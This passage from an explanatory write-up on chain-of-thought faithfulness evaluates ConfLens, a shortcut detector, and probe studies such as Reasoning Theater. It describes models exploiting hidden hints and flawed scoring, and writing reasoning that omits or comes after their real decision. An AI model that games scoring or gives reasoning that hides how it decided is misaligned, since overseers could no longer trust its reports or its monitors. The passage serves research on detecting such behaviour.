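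The comparison with the monitor doesn't settle how well decomposed verification would work. The monitor's prompt included the response but not the question, which contained the hint. The monitor also didn't judge each step separately, and some of the published shortcuts contain errors that a step verifier should catch. In the example with a stated hint, the model treats 17/6 as approximately equal to 3/7. In the example with flawed scoring, it correctly finds two terms, 1 and 15, that sum to 16, but answers 15, which is divisible by 5.

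Shortcuts from flawed scoring are wrong answers by definition, because they fail the original scoring program. The 0.91 in that column therefore doesn't measure how well ConfLens detects right answers with misleading explanations.

The example with a hidden hint is closer to the hardest case. In a class of 93 students, 70 take mathematics, 54 take a foreign language, and everyone takes at least one. With the hint, the model correctly calculated that 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics. Every step is true, so a perfect step verifier would accept the solution. Without the hint, the model did the same calculation and got 39, but then changed its answer to 28 on the grounds that 28 would fit the "options typically provided".

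This counts as a shortcut under the definition, although the model could clearly do the calculation. The definition can also err in the other direction. If a model copies a hint but could have solved the problem without it, it will still be right when the hint is removed, so its response won't count as a shortcut. Removing the hint shows whether the model needed it to answer correctly, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it.

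Zhang and colleagues tested ConfLens only on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and only on mathematics and programming. The method needs the model's output probabilities and the ability to interrupt its reasoning, which companies don't always provide. Detection was also harder earlier in training, when the model had begun to use the hidden hint but didn't yet depend on it. Shortcuts outside the laboratory may look different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most research on faithfulness plants one known cue and measures one predefined behavior. Its tests also found reasoning that contained no false statements but left out important parts of the model's decision.

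### Early confidence on easy questions

A model may also be confident early because it can produce the correct answer without written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, without planting hints. They trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer while it was still reasoning.

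On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy rose more gradually as the reasoning went on. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. One of the questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the model's eventual answer was above 90 percent the whole time.

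The later steps in that response probably didn't produce the answer, but nothing suggests that the model cheated. A detector that looks only for early confidence could still flag the response. The ConfLens experiment gives little idea of how often this would happen, because Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems, which excluded most questions a model would find easy.

False alarms could be common on multi-hop questions, many of which depend on well-known facts. In the Scarlett Johansson example, a model would be confident from the first step whether it had recalled and combined both facts before writing anything or had linked her name directly to the country. The written steps would come after the decision in both cases, but the model would have skipped a hop only in the second.
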